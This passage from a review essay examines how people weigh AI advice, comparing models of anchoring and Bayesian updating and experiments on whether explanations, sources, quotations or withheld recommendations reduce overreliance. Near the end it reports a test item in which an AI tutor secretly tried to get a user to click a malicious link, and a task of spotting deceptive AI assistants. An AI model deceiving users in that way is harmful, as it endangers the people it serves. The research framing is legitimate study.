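| Immediate recommendation | 80.0% | 76.8% | 0.435 | 0.522 |
| Delayed recommendation | 82.5% | 81.2% | 0.413 | 0.446 |
| Explanation only | 71.5% | 72.8% | 0.563 | 0.549 |

The new model does clearly better than logistic regression with immediate recommendations and slightly better with delayed ones. With explanation only, logistic regression does better on both measures, but the new model has a higher F1 score, which balances missed "yes" answers against false ones. The averaging in the explanation equation may partly explain the weaker result, since it keeps probabilities close to the middle and log loss penalizes that.

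The new model's better predictions don't establish that advice works by changing the weight people give to facts, because the model also had more information than its rivals. The rival methods had to learn each person's habits from about 15 decisions. The new model started with data on how 53 other people judged such patients and had to learn only how this person responded to the AI. A follow-up test by Li and colleagues suggests that this extra information matters a great deal. For delayed recommendations, they replaced the distribution over people with a single set of weights learned from each person's own first answers. With five decisions to learn from, log loss rose from 0.430 to 0.514. With 25, it rose only from 0.394 to 0.416.

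Li and colleagues' comparisons don't include a model in which the AI's answer simply adds a fixed bonus. Including one and giving it the same advantage would be a stronger test. The comparisons also omit some very simple rules, such as predicting that people who have recorded a first answer will keep it.

The paper's main text tests whether the model predicts people's choices, not whether those choices improved. If the AI's advice leads someone to a wrong diagnosis and the model predicts that choice, it counts as a success for the model. The appendix adds only how long people took. They spent 4.6 seconds per patient without AI, 5.0 with an immediate recommendation, 5.5 with only an explanation, and 9.9 with a delayed recommendation, which required two decisions. People who saw the recommendation immediately were no faster than those without AI, though they might have been if they had stopped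 reading the profiles. Still, both groups spent only about five seconds weighing six facts about each patient.

### Why reflective people seemed to follow the AI more

After the 30 patient cases, participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Li and colleagues classed people who solved all three as reflective, people who solved none as intuitive, and the rest as moderately reflective. If quick acceptance of advice comes from fast, automatic thinking, an immediate recommendation should influence intuitive people most.

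Contrary to expectation, an immediate recommendation had a larger estimated effect on reflective people than on intuitive or moderately reflective people. The same was true of a delayed recommendation that affirmed the first decision. When a delayed recommendation contradicted the first decision, its effect didn't differ significantly among the three groups. The results for highlighting were closer to what was expected. It redirected the attention of intuitive people significantly more than that of moderately reflective people, but the difference between intuitive and reflective people could have been due to chance.

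Li and colleagues suggest that reflective people thought harder about the advice, sensed that the AI was good, and sensibly followed its advice. This is possible, but participants got no feedback on the AI's answers across the 30 patients, so they could judge the AI only against their own opinions.

Another possible explanation is that reflective people are better at the task. When the recommendation appears immediately, nobody knows what a participant would have decided alone, so the model assumes that everyone's unaided judgements follow the same distribution. Suppose reflective people are 80% accurate alone and everyone else is 65% accurate. If their errors are unrelated to the AI's, reflective people will agree with an 87% accurate AI on 72% of patients, and the others on 61%, even if nobody looks at the advice. The extra agreement would appear in the model as a larger effect of the AI.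 This would also explain why the difference disappears when the AI contradicts a recorded first answer, since those cases are the most direct evidence of whether the advice changed someone's mind.

Estimates of the affirming shift are also doubtful because people usually keep their answer when the AI agrees with them, as they would have done anyway. For someone who never abandons an affirmed answer, a larger shift always fits the data better, so the data place no upper limit on its size. Each comparison also divides only about 50 people into three groups, so the groups are small.

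### Advice as one more piece of evidence

Rastogi and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In terms of odds, a rational person multiplies three things: the odds they would have given before seeing the patient, the strength of the evidence in the profile, and the strength of the evidence in the AI's output. Here the strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no". Real people may over- or undercount any of these, so the model raises each to a power:

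final odds = (evidence in the profile)^α × (evidence in the AI's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

An exponent of 1 gives a factor its proper weight, an exponent of 0 ignores it, and an exponent above 1 exaggerates it. β is above 1 when people anchor on the AI, and γ is above 1 when they show confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to what they already believed. People with a strongly negative β react to weak evidence for an answer by choosing the opposite one, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect.

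Suppose the diabetes model is right 87% of the time, both for patients with diabetes and for those without. A "yes" from the model is then 6.7 times (0.87/0.13) as likely for a patient with diabetes as for one without. If a person puts the odds at 10 to 1 against diabetes, based on the profile and their prior belief, the correct odds after a "yes" are 0.67 to 1 in favor, or a 40% probability, so the person should keep their "no". With β at 1.5, the anchored person's odds become 1.7 to 1 in favor, or 63%, and they follow the AI.

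The same calculation applies to the person in the earlier example, whose unaided probability was 0.45. If their view and the AI's are independent, the AI's "yes" should raise that probability to 0.85, so the person with a shift of 0.1, who stayed at "no", gave the advice too little weight. Li and colleagues' model cannot show this. A shift of 0 means ignoring the AI and a large shift means obeying it, but no value marks the right amount of influence. Rastogi and colleagues' model includes such a benchmark, so it is better suited to studying whether people rely too much on AI.

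Rastogi and colleagues' model represents how a person uses the patient's profile in less detail than Li and colleagues' model does. All the facts in the profile share a single exponent, so the model cannot describe a person who focuses on glucose and ignores HbA1c because the AI's advice is "yes". Rastogi and colleagues do include selective accessibility, the tendency to use only the data that support one's view, and represent it by a distorted α. But that captures only the net result of ignoring some facts, while Li and colleagues' model can show which facts gained weight. Li and colleagues' model has no separate term for prior belief, however, so someone who thinks diabetes is rare and someone who reads the profile cautiously can look the same.

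Yes-or-no answers also can't determine the exponents' exact values. Doubling all three exponents squares the final odds, which keeps them on the same side of 1, so the person's answers would be identical. Such answers can still show the size of β relative to the other exponents. In their first experiment, which tested whether extra time weakens anchoring, Rastogi and colleagues used the rate of agreement with the AI as a stand-in for β. They note that this makes sense only in cases where people have some reason to disagree.

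A deeper problem is that multiplying the three factors treats the profile and the AI's output as separate evidence. In the diabetes task, both the person and the AI look at the same HbA1c reading. If the AI says "yes" because of that reading, and the person has already taken it into account, the "yes" adds little, and multiplying counts the reading twice. A person could therefore have all three exponents at 1 and still be overconfident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In its model, when the person's information overlaps heavily with the AI's, giving people AI advice is never the best arrangement, and it is better to let the person decide alone or, if the AI is good enough, to let the AI decide.

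### What people's stated probabilities reveal

Asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers tests the exponents more directly. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 2026) did this with 377 Americans. A DGP is a data-generating process, here the AI's unknown way of arriving at its recommendations. For each of 160 photographs of faces, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI that was right 76% of the time then recommended "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their probability.

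From 60,252 pairs of first and final beliefs, Kovach and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.51 on the AI's recommendation and 0.78 on the participant's first belief. That first belief combines the prior and the data, which Rastogi and colleagues treat separately. Participants therefore gave the AI less weight than their own first belief, although the AI was more accurate than 98% of them had been before seeing its advice. This is the opposite of anchoring on the AI, but the design makes that result more likely because everyone committed to a belief before seeing the advice. If a belief above 50% counts as a "yes", participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2% with the advice, still well below the AI's.

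The exponents describe the average effect of the advice but not how that effect varies with a person's initial estimate. When the AI agreed with people who were already at least 90% sure that someone was over 21, they moved by less than one percentage point on average. When it contradicted people who had put the probability at 10% or less, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. People who disagreed with the AI but held moderate views moved by only about eight points. Multiplying odds produces nearly the opposite pattern, because it changes extreme probabilities least. With the estimated exponents, someone who starts at 2.5% should end up at about 10%.

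Kovach and colleagues found that a simpler rule fits the averages better than the exponent model. A person keeps their belief if the AI's recommendation is compatible with it, and otherwise moves part of the way to 50%, the nearest belief compatible with the recommendation. This rule has one adjustable number and captures 91% of the predictable variation in the final beliefs, while the exponent model has three and captures 42%.

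However, the simple rule never predicts that anyone will switch from "under 21" to "over 21", because someone who goes only part of the way from 40% to 50% is still below 50%. Accuracy couldn't have risen as it did unless some people had switched. A version of the rule in which people read "More likely Over 21" as meaning at least 68% does predict switching. For example, a person who starts at 45% ends up at about 54%. This version also fits better, capturing 95% of the variation. When Kovach and colleagues sorted participants by the model that described them best, they estimated that about two-thirds followed this version of the rule and one-third followed the exponent model.

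Half of the participants were also told how accurate the AI was, overall and for each age group. This made almost no difference to how far they moved toward the AI's advice, though it should have if people weigh advice by its reliability. Part of the reason may be that both groups had similar impressions of the AI's overall accuracy by the end. Even so, the result gives designers reason to doubt that an accuracy figure will correct how much weight people give the advice.

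Li and colleagues' model for delayed recommendations can account for part of this pattern, because it uses separate shifts for agreement and disagreement, so the AI's agreement can have little effect. But it has the same trouble with extreme beliefs. A shift that moves one person from 45% to 61% moves another from 2.5% to only about 5%, yet Kovach and colleagues' participants moved furthest from a starting point like 2.5%. The diabetes experiment could not have revealed this problem, because 5% and 32% both count as a "no". But a doctor who orders a blood test whenever the risk is above 20% would order one at 32% and not at 5%.

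## Do explanations help people tell right advice from wrong advice?

People can't use an accuracy figure to work out which of an AI's answers are wrong, and in Kovach and colleagues' experiment, showing one hardly changed how far people moved towards the advice. Reasons look more promising because people can check them. If an AI diagnoses diabetes and highlights a glucose reading, a person can judge whether the reading supports the diagnosis. Designers who attach reasons to a recommendation usually hope that people will spot wrong answers by noticing bad reasons.

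### When checking is worth the effort

An explanation can make a recommendation cheaper to check, because the person knows where to look. It can also make the recommendation look competent, so that the person sees less need to check it. A simple rule puts both effects on one scale. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not a finding from any experiment. A person checks the advice if:

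cost of checking < (1 − believed accuracy) × loss from a wrong answer × chance that a check finds the error

The right-hand side is what a check saves on average. Suppose a person believes the AI is right 90% of the time, a wrong answer loses 10 points, and a check catches 60% of errors. A check then saves 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6 points. If checking from scratch takes effort worth 1 point, the person accepts the advice unchecked. If an explanation reduces that effort to 0.4 points, checking becomes worthwhile.

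But suppose the same explanation also raises the person's belief in the AI's accuracy to 97%. A check now saves only 0.03 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.18 points, less than the 0.4 points lost by checking, so the person goes back to accepting the advice unchecked. This happens whenever the believed accuracy is above about 93%, even though the explanation has made checking easier.

A convincing explanation can justify some increase in confidence. Going from 90% to 97% means going from odds of 9 to 1 to about 32 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a convincing explanation justifies this only if the AI is about 3.6 times as likely to give one when it is right as when it is wrong. If the AI argues equally well in both cases, its explanations carry no information about whether it is right, and the person should stay at 90%. A designer who selects reasons for their persuasiveness makes this problem worse.

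### Reasons that raise acceptance of everything

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a weakness in the early experiments it reviewed, which seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In those experiments, the AI alone did better than the people it was helping, even when they saw explanations. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much better, people gain from agreeing with it more often, even if they get no better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice.

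Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for book reviews, and some answered logic questions from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for an answer to the logic questions.

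Showing people reasons for the AI's answer did not improve their overall accuracy beyond showing the answer and the AI's confidence. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that supported the answer. On both beer reviews and logic questions, the reasons made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Participants learned after every item whether their answer was correct and earned a bonus for accuracy, so a lack of feedback or incentive does not explain the result.

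Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a review, showing its reasons raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less, despite its reasons.

They also tried to fix this problem with "adaptive" explanations, which added the best evidence for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on these doubtful items, but their final accuracy was no better than when they saw only the AI's confidence. Asking users whether the explanations helped would have misled a designer, because more people found the AI useful when it gave them. For the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw adaptive explanations written by experts called the AI's assistance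 useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

### When errors are easy to see

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that experiments like this one had used tasks where an explanation saves little work, so people have no new reason to check the AI's advice. Judging a review is easy without help, and following an argument about a logic question takes about as much effort as answering it. They predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance if the task was hard and the explanation was easy to verify.

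To vary both, they used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also showed its path, either as a highlighted line or as written directions ("left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Some people took part in more than one of the five studies, which had 731 participants in all.

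| What varied | People compared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes only |
| Highlighted path or written directions | 340 | Overreliance was higher with written directions |
| How clearly the path showed an error | 286 | Clearer errors went with less overreliance |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
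| Pay that people would give up to have the path | 76 | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions |

These results fit the checking rule well. Tracing a highlighted line through a maze with 50 rows and 50 columns is much less work than solving it. Written directions save little effort, and they produced about as much overreliance as no explanation. With the bonus, people lose more when they answer wrong. In the version with the clearest errors, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, so people could see the mistake at a glance. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion in that version, but only 15 people saw it, and with three wrong suggestions each they had about 45 chances to over-rely.

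The account doesn't fully explain the earlier experiment. If explanations had only failed to make checking easier, people would have accepted wrong advice as often as they did without explanations. Bansal and colleagues' participants accepted it more often, which suggests that the explanations also made the AI look more competent.

The maze studies were unlikely to show that effect, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately tried to limit the role of trust so they could isolate the effort of checking. They referred to the system only as "the AI", whereas Bansal and colleagues had named theirs Marvin. They also called its answers suggestions, reminded people that they could reject them, and gave no accuracy figure. The explanations were also unusually informative. A path through a wall proves that something is wrong, and in these mazes it appeared whenever the AI erred and only then.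 A highlighted HbA1c level gives no such proof, because an AI can point to a real and relevant fact and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The maze studies therefore show that people will use an easy and decisive check, but not that ordinary explanations provide one.

An error in a language model's answer is easiest to spot when the answer contradicts itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how people respond to such contradictions. They gave 308 participants eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered each question correctly. An AI called Theta was right on four of the eight, but participants didn't know this and got no feedback. Its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links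 to sources.

Explanations made people follow Theta more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, as they did with Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews and logic questions. Sources increased how often people followed right answers by less than explanations did, but they made people follow wrong answers less often. When an explanation contradicted itself, people followed wrong answers less often than when it was consistent or absent.

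The difference is probably because a source lets people check the answer against something the AI didn't write. An explanation comes from the same system as the answer, and a fluent model can produce one for a right or a wrong answer. With a source, a person who doubts the figure for Brazil can open a population table. That still takes effort, and Kim and colleagues note that participants in an earlier experiment on AI search rarely clicked on the links.

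In a smaller study, researchers watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants checked sources 30 times and still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer in four of those cases. Before they saw suggested follow-up questions, they accepted ChatGPT's first answer in nine of the 13 cases where it was wrong and 33 of the 34 where it was right, so overreliance was a much bigger problem for them than underreliance.

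The finding about contradictions is less certain than the finding about sources. Kim and colleagues assigned explanations and sources at random, but not contradictions, which happened to occur in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. Those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. Contradictions are also a poor safeguard for designers to rely on, since the other nine explanations contained none.

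### Reasons in the same form as the task

Even an accurate, readable explanation can be hard to compare with the problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on visual puzzles and LSAT logic questions and got opposite results. In the puzzles, a grid of shapes has a missing piece, which the solver picks from eight options.

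In a first experiment with the visual puzzles, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing its explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text from a language model or a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the AI's answer.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
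| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People's accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer but didn't change when they then saw its explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw its reasons, so the explanations didn't help them find errors. People may have been reluctant to change their answer again, because they had already committed to one twice before the explanation appeared.

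A second experiment removed that problem by giving each group of 20 students a single form of help. Each student got ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. The groups with help were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for people without the AI. The four forms of help didn't differ significantly. Recovery, meaning that a person rejects a wrong answer and finds the right one, was least common with text explanations (16.2%) and most common when people saw the probability the AI gave to each option (37.5%). Chance could explain this gap too, and the two groups had advice from different AI models, which made different mistakes.

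Explanations from the language model helped a great deal on the logic questions. As before, each group had 20 people and there were ten questions. The AI, this time ChatGPT-5, answered six of them correctly.

| Help with logic questions | Followed right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
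| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People did better with the AI's own explanations, both when its advice was right and when it was wrong. These explanations were also the only form of help that raised people's accuracy above the AI's 60%.

Two-thirds of the 24-point gain still came from people following right advice more often, and one-third from their correcting the AI's errors more often. Each group gave 200 answers. Compared with showing only the AI's answer, adding its explanations led to 32 more correct answers where the AI was right and 16 more where it was wrong. Even with the explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

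The size of the gain is uncertain because the groups were so small. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test result (H = 22.30, with an effect size of 0.254) for recovery and for accuracy. Two different outcomes would hardly ever give identical values, so one of them is probably a copying error. The accuracy figures follow from the other two columns of the table (for the AI's explanations, 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%), but it remains unclear whether recovery differed between the groups by more than chance.

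Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped with logic questions and not with visual puzzles because reasons are easier to check when they take the same form as the problem. When the problem is a written argument, a person can compare the explanation with the text line by line. To check a written account of a pattern of shapes, they have to turn the words back into a picture, which takes effort, as with the written directions in the mazes. But the tasks also differed in the AI model, the quality of its explanations and how it spread its probabilities, so the experiments can't isolate the cause.

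Another clue is that Cohen and colleagues took the experts' explanations from Bansal and colleagues, who had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and in at most two sentences. Errors are hard to spot in arguments like these. When ChatGPT-5 defended a wrong answer in its own words, its argument may have contained slips that a careful reader could catch. Nobody has tested this directly, but if it is true, the benefit could shrink as models learn to argue more smoothly, because their mistakes would be less obvious.

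### Better judgement or better advice?

Students and online workers may lack the knowledge to spot a bad reason, but doctors should have it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short description, and asked them to type a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three randomly assigned formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

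Step-by-step reasons gave the best results. Doctors who saw them were right 12.2 percentage points more often than doctors without AI and 7.2 points more often than doctors who saw the diagnosis alone. The confidence interval for the second figure is 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true benefit could be very small. The list of five improved accuracy by only 2.5 points over no AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

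In Spitzer and colleagues' study, step-by-step reasons reduced doctors' underreliance on the AI but left overreliance about the same, compared with showing the diagnosis alone. Doctors accepted correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time with the reasons and 81% to 90% without them. They accepted wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with the reasons, and 25.0% or 30.6% with the diagnosis alone, depending on whether the brief explanation included with it was right. This comparison gives little support to the paper's conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps doctors recognise and correct the AI's errors.

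Faulty reasons didn't seem to bother the doctors much. When a correct diagnosis came with faulty step-by-step reasons, they accepted it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasons were sound. They may have judged the diagnosis directly and used the reasons only as a prompt.

The format also changed the advice. Asking a language model to reason step by step often improves its answers, and here GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases in that format and 75% when it gave only the diagnosis. If doctors accept the one extra correct diagnosis in every 20 cases nine times out of ten, and would otherwise have got those cases wrong, the better advice alone raises their accuracy by 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point gain.

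Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In a regression that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasons still had an advantage. In only those cases where the AI was equally right or equally wrong in every format, doctors were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the difference was no longer significant. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support mattered most. The experiment therefore leaves open whether reasons help doctors judge advice, though a hospital choosing a format may not need to know where the gain comes from.

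The list of five diagnoses did the most harm when the AI was wrong. In those cases, doctors accepted its top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, more than twice as often as in the other two groups. This is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, and participants in Bansal and colleagues' study became more sceptical when they saw evidence for the opposite answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking about what is missing. The justifications may also have steered doctors towards the top diagnosis, because each explained why it fitted best and the others less well.

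### What the pooled experiments add about feedback

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference to either comparison.

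It did matter whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people alone did better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI (73%) for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People who know the task well seem better able to tell when the AI is wrong. In the checking rule, this means a higher chance of finding the error, and an explanation can't easily replace that knowledge.

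Most of those experiments predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated the analysis by using AI agents to find and code experiments involving generative AI, and collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. The overall results hardly changed. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This time, however, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone.

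That association is weak evidence that explanations improve judgement. Experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in their tasks, participants or AI models, and the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests. People may also do better with the AI than alone simply because they agree more often with an AI that is more accurate than they are.

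Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, propose a reason why the 2024 analysis found no benefit. In most experiments, participants never find out which answers were right, so they can't learn what the AI's explanations look like when it is wrong. Feedback could correct an inflated belief in the AI's accuracy and teach people which kinds of reasons to distrust. Only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included a design with feedback.

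In Berger and colleagues' analysis, the results for explanations differed greatly depending on whether there was also feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval around that estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. This estimate rests on 24 effects, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

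It is plausible that feedback makes explanations useful, but the evidence comes from comparing different experiments, and a good result in an experiment with both needn't be due to either. Bansal and colleagues' participants had both, and on all three tasks they did better than either the AI or people working alone. Participants who had feedback and saw the AI's confidence but no explanation did just as well. To find out whether feedback makes explanations useful, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get explanations, feedback, both or neither. None of the 74 papers reports an experiment that varied feedback in this way.

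## Does it help to show reasons or evidence without the recommendation?

People can accept an AI's answer without using the reasons that come with it, but not if the answer is withheld. A person in the diabetes task who sees only the highlighted facts has no "yes" to anchor on and must work out what the facts suggest. If the AI's answer was wrong, the person may avoid its mistake.

But hiding the recommendation also removes correct advice. Someone who is right about 75% of patients alone would have to gain 12 percentage points from the highlights to do as well as they would by copying an AI that is right about 87%. Highlights only point to facts the person can already see, so they may not help that much. An explanation that adds something new, such as a fact the person didn't know or a quotation from a reliable source, can make up for more of the lost recommendation.

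### What people learn when they work out the answer

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) ran an early test of explanations without recommendations. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on knowing one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times, first without help, then with help from a simulated AI, and then without help again to see whether participants had learned it.

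A gain is the share of the possible improvement that someone achieves. Someone who goes from 60% to 76% correct has gained 16 of the 40 points available, or 0.40. The table shows average gains in three experiments with 221 to 268 people each. The last column shows the same participants' later gain on facts where they had no AI help and learned only whether their answer was right.

| Form of help | Gain with the help | Later gain | Later gain on facts without AI help |
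|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| First decision, then recommendation and explanation | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three forms of AI help improved decisions while people had them, but only people who saw explanations without recommendations learned more than people who had no AI help. This result held in a replication. Gajos and Mamykina had expected it because, in navigation research, people who saw their position on a map learned more about the route than people who also saw arrows for each turn.

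The experiments didn't test what happens when the AI is wrong, because the simulated AI was always right. Its explanations also revealed most of the answer. If only one meal contains avocado, a person who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat hardly needs to see the recommendation. People typically finished the study in a few minutes, so what they learned may not have lasted.

People who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, learned more from the explanations (0.388) than people who scored low (0.255). *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that low scorers learned more from explanations alone than from a recommendation with an explanation, but also ended up with the AI's wrong answers more often. This suggests that effortful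 thinking is not enough to protect people from wrong advice. One possible reason is that an explanation of a wrong answer can lead an attentive reader to that answer, which the reader may then regard as their own conclusion.

### Evidence without a verdict in fact-checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used an AI that made real mistakes. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned from them, and gave a verdict with a confidence figure. Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual workers without help were right 75.1% of the time.

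To compare forms of help, the researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right about only 60.5% of these, less often than people working alone. Nine groups saw different parts of the AI's output, and a tenth group had no help.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
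| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.)

The selected quotations, shown with the search results they came from, were the only form of help that raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it at all when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made people much less accurate when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence figure also made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. With a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, the drop in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, so it seems to have mattered that the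 AI picked out the relevant passages.

The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, so they could be correct even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Links to sources had a similar advantage in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Jain and colleagues also showed one group two complete arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". This didn't cause overreliance, but overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly lower than without help. This group had twice as much text to read as any other, and people may have ignored it.

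The benefit of quotations is not firmly established. If they had no effect, a difference in overall accuracy this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But nine forms of help were tested, so the probability that at least one would look this good by chance is much higher. When workers could earn a bonus for accuracy, those with quotations were right 72.4% of the time and those without help 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

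The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, more experienced workers correctly judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences without help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and the full output with its confidence figure lowered it to 70.0%.

### Two answers, or part of a solution

A designer can also show the AI's top answers and let the person choose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with a short explanation of each. The 122 test questions ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive AI assistants, and the AI had low confidence on all of them. People were right 28.4% of the time on their own and 38.3% of the time when shown the two answers, about as often as the AI alone (37.7%).

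The two suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% when the AI's own answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a gain that could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues see overreliance because people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI was wrong. This isn't overreliance by Jain and colleagues' definition, which requires people to do worse than they would alone, because accuracy didn't fall in those cases.

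A second answer probably helped less than it could have, because people tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right. No group saw only the AI's top answer, so the experiment can't show whether two answers work better than one.

Xu and colleagues also tested a partial solution. The AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, proposed answers to them, and asked the person to answer those on which its confidence was below 80%. It then combined the answers into a final one, which the person never saw. When the AI's own answer to the full question was right, this method was right 35.8% of the time, compared with 60.9% for people who saw two complete answers. When the AI's own answer was wrong, the two methods were right about equally often (20.5% and 24.6%). The results for partial solutions also depend on how well the AI combined the answers.

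Splitting worked best for questions that require several separate look-ups. On one such set, accuracy with splitting was 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI alone. But splitting failed on every question about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI doing the splitting produced ten questions about gardening, the apparent subject of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A partial solution can therefore pass on the AI's misunderstanding of a problem even when it doesn't show the AI's answer.

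### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that hiding the recommendation isn't enough if the explanation still covers only the AI's preferred answer. He proposes "evaluative AI", decision aids that work like a friend he calls Prudence. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never offers an answer. Miller contrasts Prudence with another friend, Bluster, who always gives an opinion and then defends it.

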